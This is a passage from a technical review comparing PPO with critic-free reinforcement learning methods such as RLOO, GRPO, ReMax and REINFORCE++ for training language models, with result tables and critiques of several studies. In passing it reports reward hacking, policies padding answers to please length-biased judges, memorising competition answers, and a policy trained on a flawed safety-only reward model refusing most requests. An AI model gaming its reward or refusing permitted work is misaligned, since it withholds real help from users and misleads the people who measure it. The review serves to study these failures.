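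PPO received far more tuning than REINFORCE. Its grid had 75 combinations of settings (five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes), while REINFORCE's had eight. Wang and colleagues say they searched more because PPO was more sensitive to its settings. They also started the critic from the reward model, trained it for 30 steps before relying on it, saved PPO's checkpoints more often and gave PPO a second round of training from the best policy of the first. REINFORCE generated four times as many answers per training step, according to the paper, but used only 28% more compute in total (64 node-hours against 50).

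Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic introduced bias and made training unstable, whereas the leave-one-out baseline is unbiased. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their hyperparameter grid left out $\lambda$, so a run with $\lambda=1$ could have narrowed the gap.

The reward model may have made the critic harder to train. Its scores for answers in a standard benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that a score means little except in comparison with other answers to the same prompt. Offsets that vary by prompt produce this pattern, and PPO's critic has to learn them. Initializing the critic from the reward model may have helped, but it is unclear how much.

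This is the strongest evidence that RLOO can beat a carefully tuned PPO on a learned reward model. It comes from one base model and one reward model, and PPO did not improve much on the starting model, so it is unclear how general the result is. Xu and colleagues did not have this problem with PPO on a smaller model.

### ReMax and cheaper updates

Li and colleagues' comparison of ReMax with PPO emphasises training time and memory more than quality. Besides the shorter training time, they report that ReMax uses about 46% less GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their best-known quality result is a Mistral 7B model trained with ReMax, which scored 94.78% on the original AlpacaEval and 7.739 on MT-Bench, ahead of other open models of its size at the time. This shows that ReMax can produce a strong model, but the other models differed in training data and starting point as well as algorithm,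 so the ranking doesn't show how PPO would have done with the same reward model.

The name of a newer method, PS-PPO, suggests a comparison with PPO, but Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, use the name for a method without a critic. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and takes its advantages from a group of answers. To save computation, it trains on only the beginning of each answer, up to a randomly chosen cutoff. If $\xi_t$ is the probability that token $t$ comes before the cutoff or at it, the update divides that token's gradient by $\xi_t$:

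$$\hat G = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}\frac{1}{\xi_t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $H_i$ is the cutoff for answer $i$. A token that the method keeps a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is kept, so the average update is the same as if the method had trained on full answers. The updates are noisier, though, and PS-PPO chooses the cutoff probabilities to limit this noise.

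Hwang and Kim tested the method mainly on mathematics, where it reduced the time per update by 33% to 45% with about the same accuracy as other critic-free methods. In text-generation experiments with graded rewards, they also report competitive rewards and savings in time and memory. The main comparisons include RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, but not PPO with a critic. The results therefore show that critic-free training can be made more efficient, but not whether it is better than PPO.

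One of their measurements bears on what a critic could contribute. They stopped a mathematics model partway through its answers, generated 32 continuations from each point and counted how many reached the correct result. The success rate, which is what a critic tries to predict, often settled well before the end of the answer. Information about when the outcome was decided could be valuable in long answers, but methods that give every token the same advantage don't use it. This seems to have done little or no harm in the short dialogues and summaries of the RLOO study.

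### REINFORCE++ on Arena-Hard

Hu and colleagues compared the basic version of REINFORCE++ with three other critic-free methods. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet with reinforcement learning. The reward model was trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs, and the policies were trained on 20,000 varied prompts.

| Method | Answers generated per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length, tokens | Score per token |
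|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 | 0.0544 |
| REINFORCE++, batch-wide | 1 | 46.7 | 832 | 0.0561 |
| ReMax | 2 | 45.1 | 805 | 0.0560 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 | 0.0515 |

The four methods' scores in the table differ by at most 2.2 points. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error, but Wang and colleagues report margins of up to about 3 points for mid-range scores on this benchmark. Repeating the experiment could easily change the order of the methods. Hu and colleagues describe REINFORCE++ and GRPO as statistically tied.

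They put more weight on the score per token, where REINFORCE++ comes first. This is a poor measure of quality because a policy that wrote 416 tokens and scored 23.4 would get nearly the same figure as REINFORCE++ while winning half as often. REINFORCE++ also leads ReMax by only 0.0001 on this measure. Judges may reward length, but a length-corrected score like AlpacaEval's would deal with that more directly.

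The most useful result is that training with one answer per prompt matched GRPO with four. If prompt-dependent offsets added noise to the batch-wide baseline, the effect was too small to show in the final score. Perhaps the large number of different prompts in each batch offset the noise, or this reward model's prompt-dependent offsets were small.

The April 2025 version of the paper also included the group-baseline variant of REINFORCE++ in this comparison, with a score of 44.2, but the November version leaves it out. That score was the lowest of the five, though within a few points of the highest. It was almost equal to RLOO's 44.6, as expected from two methods with such similar advantages. The variant's low score is consistent with Hu and colleagues' later advice to use the basic version of REINFORCE++ for general RLHF.

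In the text of the April version, Hu and colleagues also promised a comparison with PPO, but neither that version's table nor the November one has a row for it. On a reward model trained from human preferences, they therefore provide evidence that REINFORCE++ performs about as well as other critic-free methods, but none about how it compares with PPO. The training curves they cite on reward hacking don't include PPO either.

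### What happened when the reward model changed

One policy can score higher than another because its algorithm raises the reward more effectively, even if reward-model errors hurt both algorithms equally. Measuring robustness therefore requires changing the reward model and comparing how much each method's performance drops. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both made such changes for PPO.

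Wang and colleagues repeated their PPO training with an older reward model. It ranked 88.8% of the answer pairs correctly on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 94.1% for the newer one. PPO's score fell from 43.8 to 38.2 on AlpacaEval and from 58.6 to 49.3 on Arena-Hard. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard, so training with the older reward model made it worse on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not run REINFORCE with the older reward model. REINFORCE might have lost less than PPO, or it might have lost more because it is more effective at raising whatever reward it receives.

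Xu and colleagues trained the reward model for the Anthropic dialogues on only the helpfulness part of the preference data. The PPO policy's score from the separate reward model fell from 0.718 to 0.602. Since the policy had started at 0.532, it lost about 60% of its improvement. DPO, trained on the same reduced data, lost about 85% of a much smaller improvement (own calculation). PPO thus ended with a higher score than DPO and kept a larger share of its improvement, but a comparison with DPO provides little evidence about methods that use a reward model without a critic.

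In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues used pairs of answers labelled for both helpfulness and safety. When they removed pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, the reward model learned to reward only safety, a clear systematic error. The PPO policy then often refused to answer. Compared with training on the full data, its helpfulness score dropped from 1.69 to −8.04, and its share of safe answers fell slightly, from 99.5% to 94.9%. In theory, RLOO and ReMax should also move towards refusals under this reward model, but Xu and colleagues did not train them on it.

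## Comparisons on tasks with checkable answers

Most recent comparisons of PPO with critic-free methods avoid learned reward models. They train on mathematics, programming or tool use with verifiable rewards, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The results are easier to interpret because the reward is almost the same as real quality. A policy that solves more new problems has improved, whereas one that a GPT-4 judge prefers may only be writing longer answers.

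These comparisons provide little evidence about robustness to reward-model error because the rewards come from checking answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 on every problem, so the reward has no prompt-dependent offset, and padding an answer doesn't raise its reward. The answers are also much longer than in most RLHF experiments, often thousands of tokens compared with about 60 for the dialogues in the RLOO study, and many runs have no KL penalty. The evidence that carries over to RLHF is mainly about noise and bias in the advantages, which affect training whatever the source of the reward.

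### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

The most extensive of these comparisons is *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Earlier studies had usually compared PPO and GRPO at a single batch size, but this one varied the number of answers per policy update, the length of the task, and how far PPO relies on its critic.

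| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Answers per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

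The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a simulated body run. In the terminal tasks, a language model typed commands into a computer's shell, and hidden tests checked the computer's final state.

Both methods trained the policy with the same objective, which ignores any token whose probability ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5 instead of using PPO's clipping. "PPO" here therefore means estimating advantages with a critic, and "GRPO" means estimating them from a group of answers. Using the same objective removes many of the differences that make the RLOO study hard to interpret.

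Wei and colleagues controlled PPO's reliance on the critic by adjusting $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

With this rule, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, regardless of the answer's length. The weight is nearly zero for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$. The rest comes from the critic's predictions (bootstrapping). The critics always learned from the actual final reward.

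The critics also received information that the policy did not: the correct answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. This doesn't bias the gradient by itself, because the extra information doesn't depend on which token the policy samples next. But it could make the critics unusually accurate, and ordinary RLHF has no correct answer to give them.

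Wei and colleagues checked this in mathematics by training critics without the hidden information. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the uninformed one 53%. Yet the policies' average accuracy on the test problems differed by at most 0.3 points. The check used only $\alpha=1.5$, where PPO relies least on the critic's predictions, so it doesn't show how much the information helped at lower values. They did not run this check on the terminal tasks.

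### Why the better method can depend on batch size

A larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so with a large enough batch, a noisy unbiased method should outperform a less noisy biased one. To work out how large the batch must be, Wei and colleagues consider only the gradient's direction, because optimisers such as AdamW make the size of an update nearly independent of the gradient's length.

They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so $c=1$ means that the estimate points the right way on average. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is then approximately

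$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Multiplying every advantage by the same constant changes neither number, so the measure avoids the flaw in Hu and colleagues' definition of bias, under which even a harmless change of scale counts as an error.

Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both $c$ and $\nu$. If PPO is better at small batches and GRPO has the better alignment, GRPO overtakes at

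$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

Suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, PPO with heavy bootstrapping has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=400$, and PPO with light bootstrapping has $c=0.98$ and $\nu=700$. These values, chosen here for illustration, give the following expected cosines.

| Answers per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
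|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version at about 2,200 answers and the lightly bootstrapped one at about 6,600. GRPO and the lightly bootstrapped version are still less than 0.01 apart at 10,000 answers, so actual training runs would probably end in a tie.

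The model also explains why longer tasks could favour a critic. If the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy gradient is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of tokens or actions and $C$ limits how much each one contributes, so the noise can grow in proportion to length. The bound doesn't prove that it grows this much, but if it does for both methods, the crossover moves to proportionally larger batches.

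Wei and colleagues could measure these quantities in the control tasks, where they used about two million attempts to estimate the true gradient. They calculated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 and predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As the task grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. From update 500 in HalfCheetah, PPO's gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. They did not test the full model on language models, so it remains only a plausible explanation of the training results there.

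### What happened in training

In the control tasks, GRPO led or tied at the largest batch size in 15 of 18 comparisons. As predicted, it needed larger batches to lead on longer tasks. Against heavily bootstrapped PPO in Pendulum, GRPO led from a batch size of 4 on tasks of five actions, 256 on tasks of 25, and 65,536 on tasks of 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with lighter bootstrapping still led at a batch size of 65,536.

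For the language models, the table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and average reward on two sets of terminal tasks, both as percentages.

| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
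| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points at 4 answers per update and by 1.9 at 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with the version using $\alpha=0.5$, where a tie is a difference of no more than twice its standard error. GRPO narrowly beat the version using $\alpha=1.5$ at 1,024 and tied with it at 4,096. All these gaps are small compared with either method's improvement over the untrained model, which scored 20.0.

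GRPO's group size probably explains some of PPO's lead at the smallest batches. With four answers per update, GRPO sampled two answers to each of two problems, while PPO sampled one answer to each of four. If the policy solves each problem half the time, the two answers to a problem get equal rewards half the time, which gives GRPO no training signal. This would happen for both problems in a quarter of batches (own calculation). A critic-free method that needs only one answer per prompt, such as the basic version of REINFORCE++, might have shared some of PPO's advantage over GRPO, but the study did not include one.

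On the terminal tasks, PPO's best version led by 4.7 points at 128 answers per update and by 5.9 at 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. These results are less certain because each configuration was trained only once, and the standard errors cover only the variation between eight evaluations of the finished policy. A lead could therefore be the result of a lucky training run.

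The results agree with the RLOO study about $\lambda$, at least for large batches. At 1,024 answers per update, accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the lightest bootstrapping than with the heaviest. In the control tasks, setting $\lambda$ to 1, so that the critic served only as a baseline, gave almost the same scores as $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size. Most of the critic's benefit in those tasks came from providing a good baseline at each step.

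All runs in a given task had the same number of updates, so larger batches used more compute. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining shared by all the PPO runs, but even with all of that included, PPO would use less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO (own calculation). At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

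RLHF answers are usually short, so by this reasoning critic-free methods would match PPO at fairly small batch sizes, which would fit RLOO's good results on dialogues and summaries. A learned reward model could favor either PPO or critic-free methods, because its offsets give the critic more to learn, while its graded scores can cause problems for GRPO.

The control tasks illustrate this problem because their rewards are also graded. With pass/fail rewards and up to 16 answers per group, the standard deviation of a group with mixed results is at least 0.24, so GRPO's division magnifies differences about fourfold at most. Graded rewards have no such minimum, so Wei and colleagues ran most of their control experiments without the division. Adding it hardly changed the scores in five of the six settings. In Pendulum with 25 actions, however, the standard deviations of different groups came to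 differ by a factor of several hundred, and GRPO with the division fell behind.

### REINFORCE++ and PPO on tool use

In their paper's only direct comparison of REINFORCE++ with PPO, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to solve competition mathematics by writing and running Python code. Each score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

| Competition | REINFORCE++, group baseline | GRPO | PPO |
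|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.83 | 31.66 | 30.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.18 | 21.87 | 21.66 |
| HMMT 2025 | 17.91 | 16.97 | 15.00 |
| HMMT 2024 | 18.95 | 17.70 | 18.43 |
| CMIMC | 25.62 | 24.68 | 23.95 |
| Average | 24.10 | 22.58 | 21.85 |

On average, REINFORCE++ leads GRPO by 1.5 points and PPO by 2.3. AIME 2025 accounts for 70% of the lead over GRPO and half of the lead over PPO. Without it, the leads shrink to 0.6 and 1.4 points (own calculation). AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 5.3-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two problems.

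Hu and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many training runs each row is based on. They also do not report PPO's $\lambda$ or how they prepared its critic, both of which can determine whether PPO works at all on long answers. The methods differ in more than normalisation, since GRPO and REINFORCE++ use different KL penalties. The table shows that REINFORCE++ can perform about as well as PPO on this task, but it is weak evidence that REINFORCE++ is better. The paper's other reasoning tests, on a tiny set of problems and on logic puzzles, compare REINFORCE++ only with GRPO.

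### Repairing the critic

Researchers who want to keep the critic argue that its failures have specific, fixable causes. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed PPO run. After training on mathematics with a standard recipe, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 5% of the AIME 2024 problems. Its answers had become much shorter, and it no longer reasoned before answering.

They attribute the collapse largely to two practices carried over from RLHF. The first is starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic starts out wrong about nearly every token. This initialization worked for Stiennon and colleagues on short summaries, but the errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. The second is setting $\lambda$ to 0.95, which means almost none of the final reward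 reaches tokens a few hundred positions before the end. Because the critic's training targets use the same formula, it then learns mainly from its own early errors.

VAPO trains the critic for 50 steps before it starts updating the policy. It sets $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of each answer, using the formula that Wei and colleagues later adopted. It also includes four changes unrelated to the critic. Yue and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see what each contributed.

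| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without training the critic first | 11 |
| Without λ = 1 for the critic's targets | 33 |
| Without adjusting λ to answer length | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Standard PPO | 5 |

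The three changes to the critic matter most, and removing just the first brings back the collapse. The score drops from removing each change add up to far more than the 55 points between standard PPO and VAPO, so the changes depend on one another. No row therefore shows how much a change would add to standard PPO.

VAPO scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method based on GRPO, and 47 for DeepSeek's GRPO model. All three started from the same base model, but Yue and colleagues took the DAPO and GRPO scores from earlier reports. Like VAPO, DAPO uses the higher clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens, but it lacks the extra imitation of correct answers, so the closest comparison is with the version of VAPO without this imitation, which scored 54. A four-point lead on 30 problems is encouraging for PPO but hardly decisive. Yue and colleagues also note that Open-Reasoner-Zero,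 an earlier system that used PPO with $\lambda=1$, performed about as well as GRPO and DAPO.

VAPO's lead doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Wei and colleagues. VAPO uses $\alpha=0.05$, so it relies on the critic more than their most heavily bootstrapped version, which did worse than GRPO at 1,024 answers per update. But each VAPO update uses only 512 answers, and long chains of reasoning should raise the batch size at which GRPO overtakes methods with a critic.

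A critic can also fail when $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no bootstrapping. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first involves answers that hit the length limit. Developers often leave these out of training because their rewards are unreliable, but a critic trained without them learns to predict the average reward of finished answers only.

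Suppose the policy finishes half its answers, and the finished ones earn 0.8 on average and the others 0. If the critic learns from all answers, it predicts 0.4, so finished answers have an average advantage of +0.4 and the policy learns to finish. If the critic learns only from finished answers, it predicts 0.8, so their average advantage is zero and the policy doesn't learn to finish (own illustration). In the experiment, nearly all answers eventually hit the limit, while the average reward of the few finished ones kept rising. EasyPPO avoids this by leaving unfinished answers out of the policy's updates but keeping them in the critic's.

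The second failure comes from differences in how much rewards vary between prompts. When the critic predicts $V$ for a prompt and the sampled reward is $R$, the average size of its squared gradient is proportional to

$$(V-\mathbb{E}[R])^2 + \text{Var}(R).$$

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second remains. Prompts with highly variable rewards then dominate the critic's training, even if it has little left to learn about them. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. GRPO divides the policy's advantages by the same quantity, changing which prompts the policy learns from most. Dividing the critic's loss is safer because the best prediction for each prompt is still its average reward. But to estimate the standard deviation, EasyPPO samples 16 or 32 answers per prompt, which gives up one of PPO's benefits over group methods.

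The third change is to split each batch into four parts when training the critic, so that an extreme gradient affects fewer answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on programming problems with graded scores, on AIME 2024 and on questions that require a search engine. EasyPPO's best scores were 1.9, 1.5 and 3.7 points higher than standard PPO's. EasyPPO never collapsed, while each of the other PPO variants, including VAPO without its imitation of correct answers, collapsed on at least one task. Most of these results come from one run per method and task. On the programming problems, they repeated the experiment with three runs of EasyPPO, none of which collapsed, and three of PPO with only the first change, two of which did.

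None of the methods compared was critic-free, so the results do not show whether EasyPPO would beat GRPO or RLOO. They are still relevant to RLHF because a learned reward model gives graded scores whose spread differs between prompts, as in the programming task, where the critic caused the most problems. *VRPO* proposes a similar fix for noisy rewards.

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes PPO's instability to how the policy is updated. Early runs took 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch and broke down. With one small step on the full batch, PPO trained steadily for hundreds of steps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' PPO took a single policy step per batch and still collapsed on some tasks.

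### Batch-wide against group normalisation

Hu and colleagues cite three later studies as independent support for batch-wide normalisation. The first, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested common training techniques one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training used 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and 1,024 answers per batch. All the methods were critic-free. Jian Hu, first author on the REINFORCE++ paper, also co-wrote this study, so it is not fully independent.

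Liu and colleagues got the best results by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as REINFORCE++ with a group baseline does. This outperformed GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, at both model sizes. They report training curves but no table of final scores.

Taking both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch, as the basic version of REINFORCE++ does, worked less well. It made training unstable on easy problems, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation fixed this. On hard problems the division made little difference. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy soon solves nearly all the easy problems, so the standard deviation becomes very small and dividing by it inflates the advantages. If 99% of the answers in a batch are correct, a wrong answer gets an advantage of about −10, whereas in GRPO with groups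 of eight the advantage is never below −2.65 (own calculation).

They also suggest that a batch-wide standard deviation works well with a group mean because it makes the updates smaller, but the formulas imply that it makes them larger than GRPO's. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the average squared advantage at 1. Under GRPO, groups whose rewards are all equal contribute zero, so the average falls as more problems become too easy or too hard. At 99% accuracy it would be about 0.08 (own derivation). The combination may well be better than GRPO, but probably for another reason, such as giving less weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves or fails.

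The second study is ScaleRL (2025), by Khatri and colleagues. According to Hu and colleagues, it compared the two kinds of normalisation in experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours and found the batch-wide kind "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance" to GRPO's. Such a slight advantage in such large experiments suggests that both methods work and the choice between them matters little. Wei and colleagues cite ScaleRL's finding that models trained with larger batches learned more slowly at first but ended up at a higher level. Wei and colleagues used a fixed number of updates in their own runs, so longer training might have changed some of the gaps between batch sizes.

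The third study, DLER (2025), trained models to give shorter answers by cutting off those that exceeded a limit. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy declined with group normalisation but stayed stable with batch-wide normalisation. DLER comes closest of the three studies to testing robustness to reward error, because cutting off an answer can turn correct reasoning into a wrong answer.

These results concern how to scale advantages rather than whether to drop the critic. The most successful method in *Tricks or Traps?* used a separate baseline for each prompt, so the study also doesn't support the batch-wide baseline that Hu and colleagues credit with preventing overfitting.

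### Rankings that change with model size

Nearly all the comparisons above used one or two model sizes, and a ranking at one size may not hold at another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) built a common framework for 51 training algorithms and compared eight of them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO came first with 58.0%, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8%, and imitation of correct answers, which had been second at the smaller size, came last with 76.4%.

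PPO was among the 51 algorithms but not among the eight that Li compared across model sizes, and Li ran the GRPO variants only on the two smallest models. The reversal was between imitation and methods that learn from fixed pairs of answers, so it is not evidence that PPO and GRPO would swap ranks in a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Li found that LoRA hardly affected the results at 3 billion parameters, but did not train the largest model without it.

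Two other results bear more directly on how much weight a gap of one or two points deserves. At 1.5 billion parameters, three versions of GRPO with different loss functions scored 58.0%, 39.6% and 5.2%. The third run failed, and the lower two scores came from earlier checkpoints, but even the gap between the first two is many times larger than any between PPO and GRPO in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. The choice of test also mattered, with the best and worst of five methods 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.5 points apart on MATH, a harder set of problems. GRPO ranked first on GSM8K and fourth on MATH. Li attributes much of the GSM8K gap to formatting. Before any of this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the required format exactly and 62.9% when the scoring program accepted other formats.

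## Tests that change the training prompts

The April 2025 version of the REINFORCE++ paper reports four tests intended to show how a method performs when the prompts change, which a comparison on one set of prompts can't show. The first three use verifiable rewards, and the last uses a learned reward model.

| Training prompts | Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems from AIME 2024 | The same 30 problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
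| | AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Puzzles with eight people | 20 | 36 |
| | Average over all puzzle sizes | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| About 8,000 problems from MATH | MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |
| | AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| | AMC 2023 | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| 20,000 general prompts (RLHF) | Average of four mathematics and code tests | 83.46 | 85.45 |

### The proposed mechanism

Hu and colleagues argue that RLOO and GRPO overfit because they train on several answers to the same prompt and judge them against one another. On an easy prompt, this quickly teaches the policy to repeat the best-scoring answer. Using several answers per prompt also makes the batch less varied, which they say causes overfitting on particular tokens.

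The basic version of REINFORCE++ can differ from these methods in the number of answers per prompt and the choice of baseline. An experiment has to vary these separately to show which one matters.

Hu and colleagues also write that PPO "does not suffer significantly from this issue", because its critic retains what it learned from earlier prompts, but none of the four tests includes PPO. If they are right, dropping the critic makes training less robust to prompts, and REINFORCE++ only restores robustness that PPO already had.

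As shown earlier, a baseline affects only the noise in the updates, but with a batch-wide baseline this noise may encourage overfitting on easy prompts. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives every answer to a prompt that the policy always solves an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Under batch-wide normalisation, if half the answers in the batch are correct, every answer to that prompt gets an advantage of +1. The resulting updates cancel on average, but each one makes the sampled answer more probable, so the policy can keep drifting towards a fixed answer on a prompt it already solves (own derivation).

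### Thirty competition problems

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. GRPO overfitted, solving nearly all of these problems but almost none from AIME 2025. Its responses averaged 30 tokens, compared with 425 for REINFORCE++. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 30 tokens are enough to state a memorised answer but hardly enough to derive one.

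It is much less clear that REINFORCE++ generalised. Its score of 2.5% on 30 problems is less than one problem, so it must be an average over several attempts. Hu and colleagues also report scores for 16 attempts per problem, 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++, but the much larger gap between these is hard to interpret. GRPO's score can't be 0.4% of problems solved at least once, because one problem is 3.3% of the test. If 0.4 is a fraction, both methods solved 12 of the 30 problems. If it is the percentage of correct answers among all 480 attempts, GRPO got two right (own calculation). The second reading fits the paper's description of GRPO's score as almost zero, but it would mean that the two scores measure different things.

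The 40.0 is also hard to reconcile with the 2.5. If 2.5% of single attempts succeed, 16 attempts per problem should on average solve at most 33% of the problems, and would reach 33% only if all the problems were equally hard (own calculation).

Both policies probably did worse on AIME 2025 than the model they started from. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.7% on this test before reinforcement learning, averaged over eight attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different prompt wording and sampling settings.

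Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained this model with GRPO on very few problems, and it did not collapse.

| GRPO training set | AIME 2025 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 22.4 |
| 1 problem | 10.8 | 40.2 |
| 16 random problems | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| 1,209 problems | 14.6 | 42.8 |

So a group baseline and a tiny set of prompts aren't enough to cause the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. One possible cause is the KL penalty, but Hu and colleagues don't give its strength for that run. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a small KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. But when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem, removing both, along with weight decay, lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, only from 74.8 to 71.8.

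Problem difficulty seems a more likely cause. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model could already do nearly every step of that one problem, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model solved AIME 2024 problems only 12% of the time. When a policy can rarely reason its way to the answer, more of its successes are lucky guesses, which need few tokens. Training would then favour short guesses until the policy had memorised the answers. This account is untested and doesn't explain why REINFORCE++ would be less affected.

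The policies that Hu and colleagues compared had also learned different amounts. On a sample of 15 training problems, GRPO reached full accuracy within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ usually took 10 to 20. At the final test, REINFORCE++ still solved only 71% of the training problems. Testing both methods at the same training accuracy would show whether REINFORCE++ generalises better or just memorises more slowly.

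Wang, Yang and colleagues tested PPO, which Hu and colleagues did not. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, its average score over the six tests rose from 17.6 to 33.8 with one training problem and to 35.4 with 1,209. GRPO reached 35.7 with a different single problem and 35.9 with the 1,209. Neither method did much worse with one problem than with 1,209. But the researchers chose these single problems partly because they worked well, so the results don't show how well an arbitrary problem would work.

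Memorising a training problem did not necessarily harm the policy's performance on other problems. In GRPO training on a single problem, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. After about 1,400 steps, the policy's answers to the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

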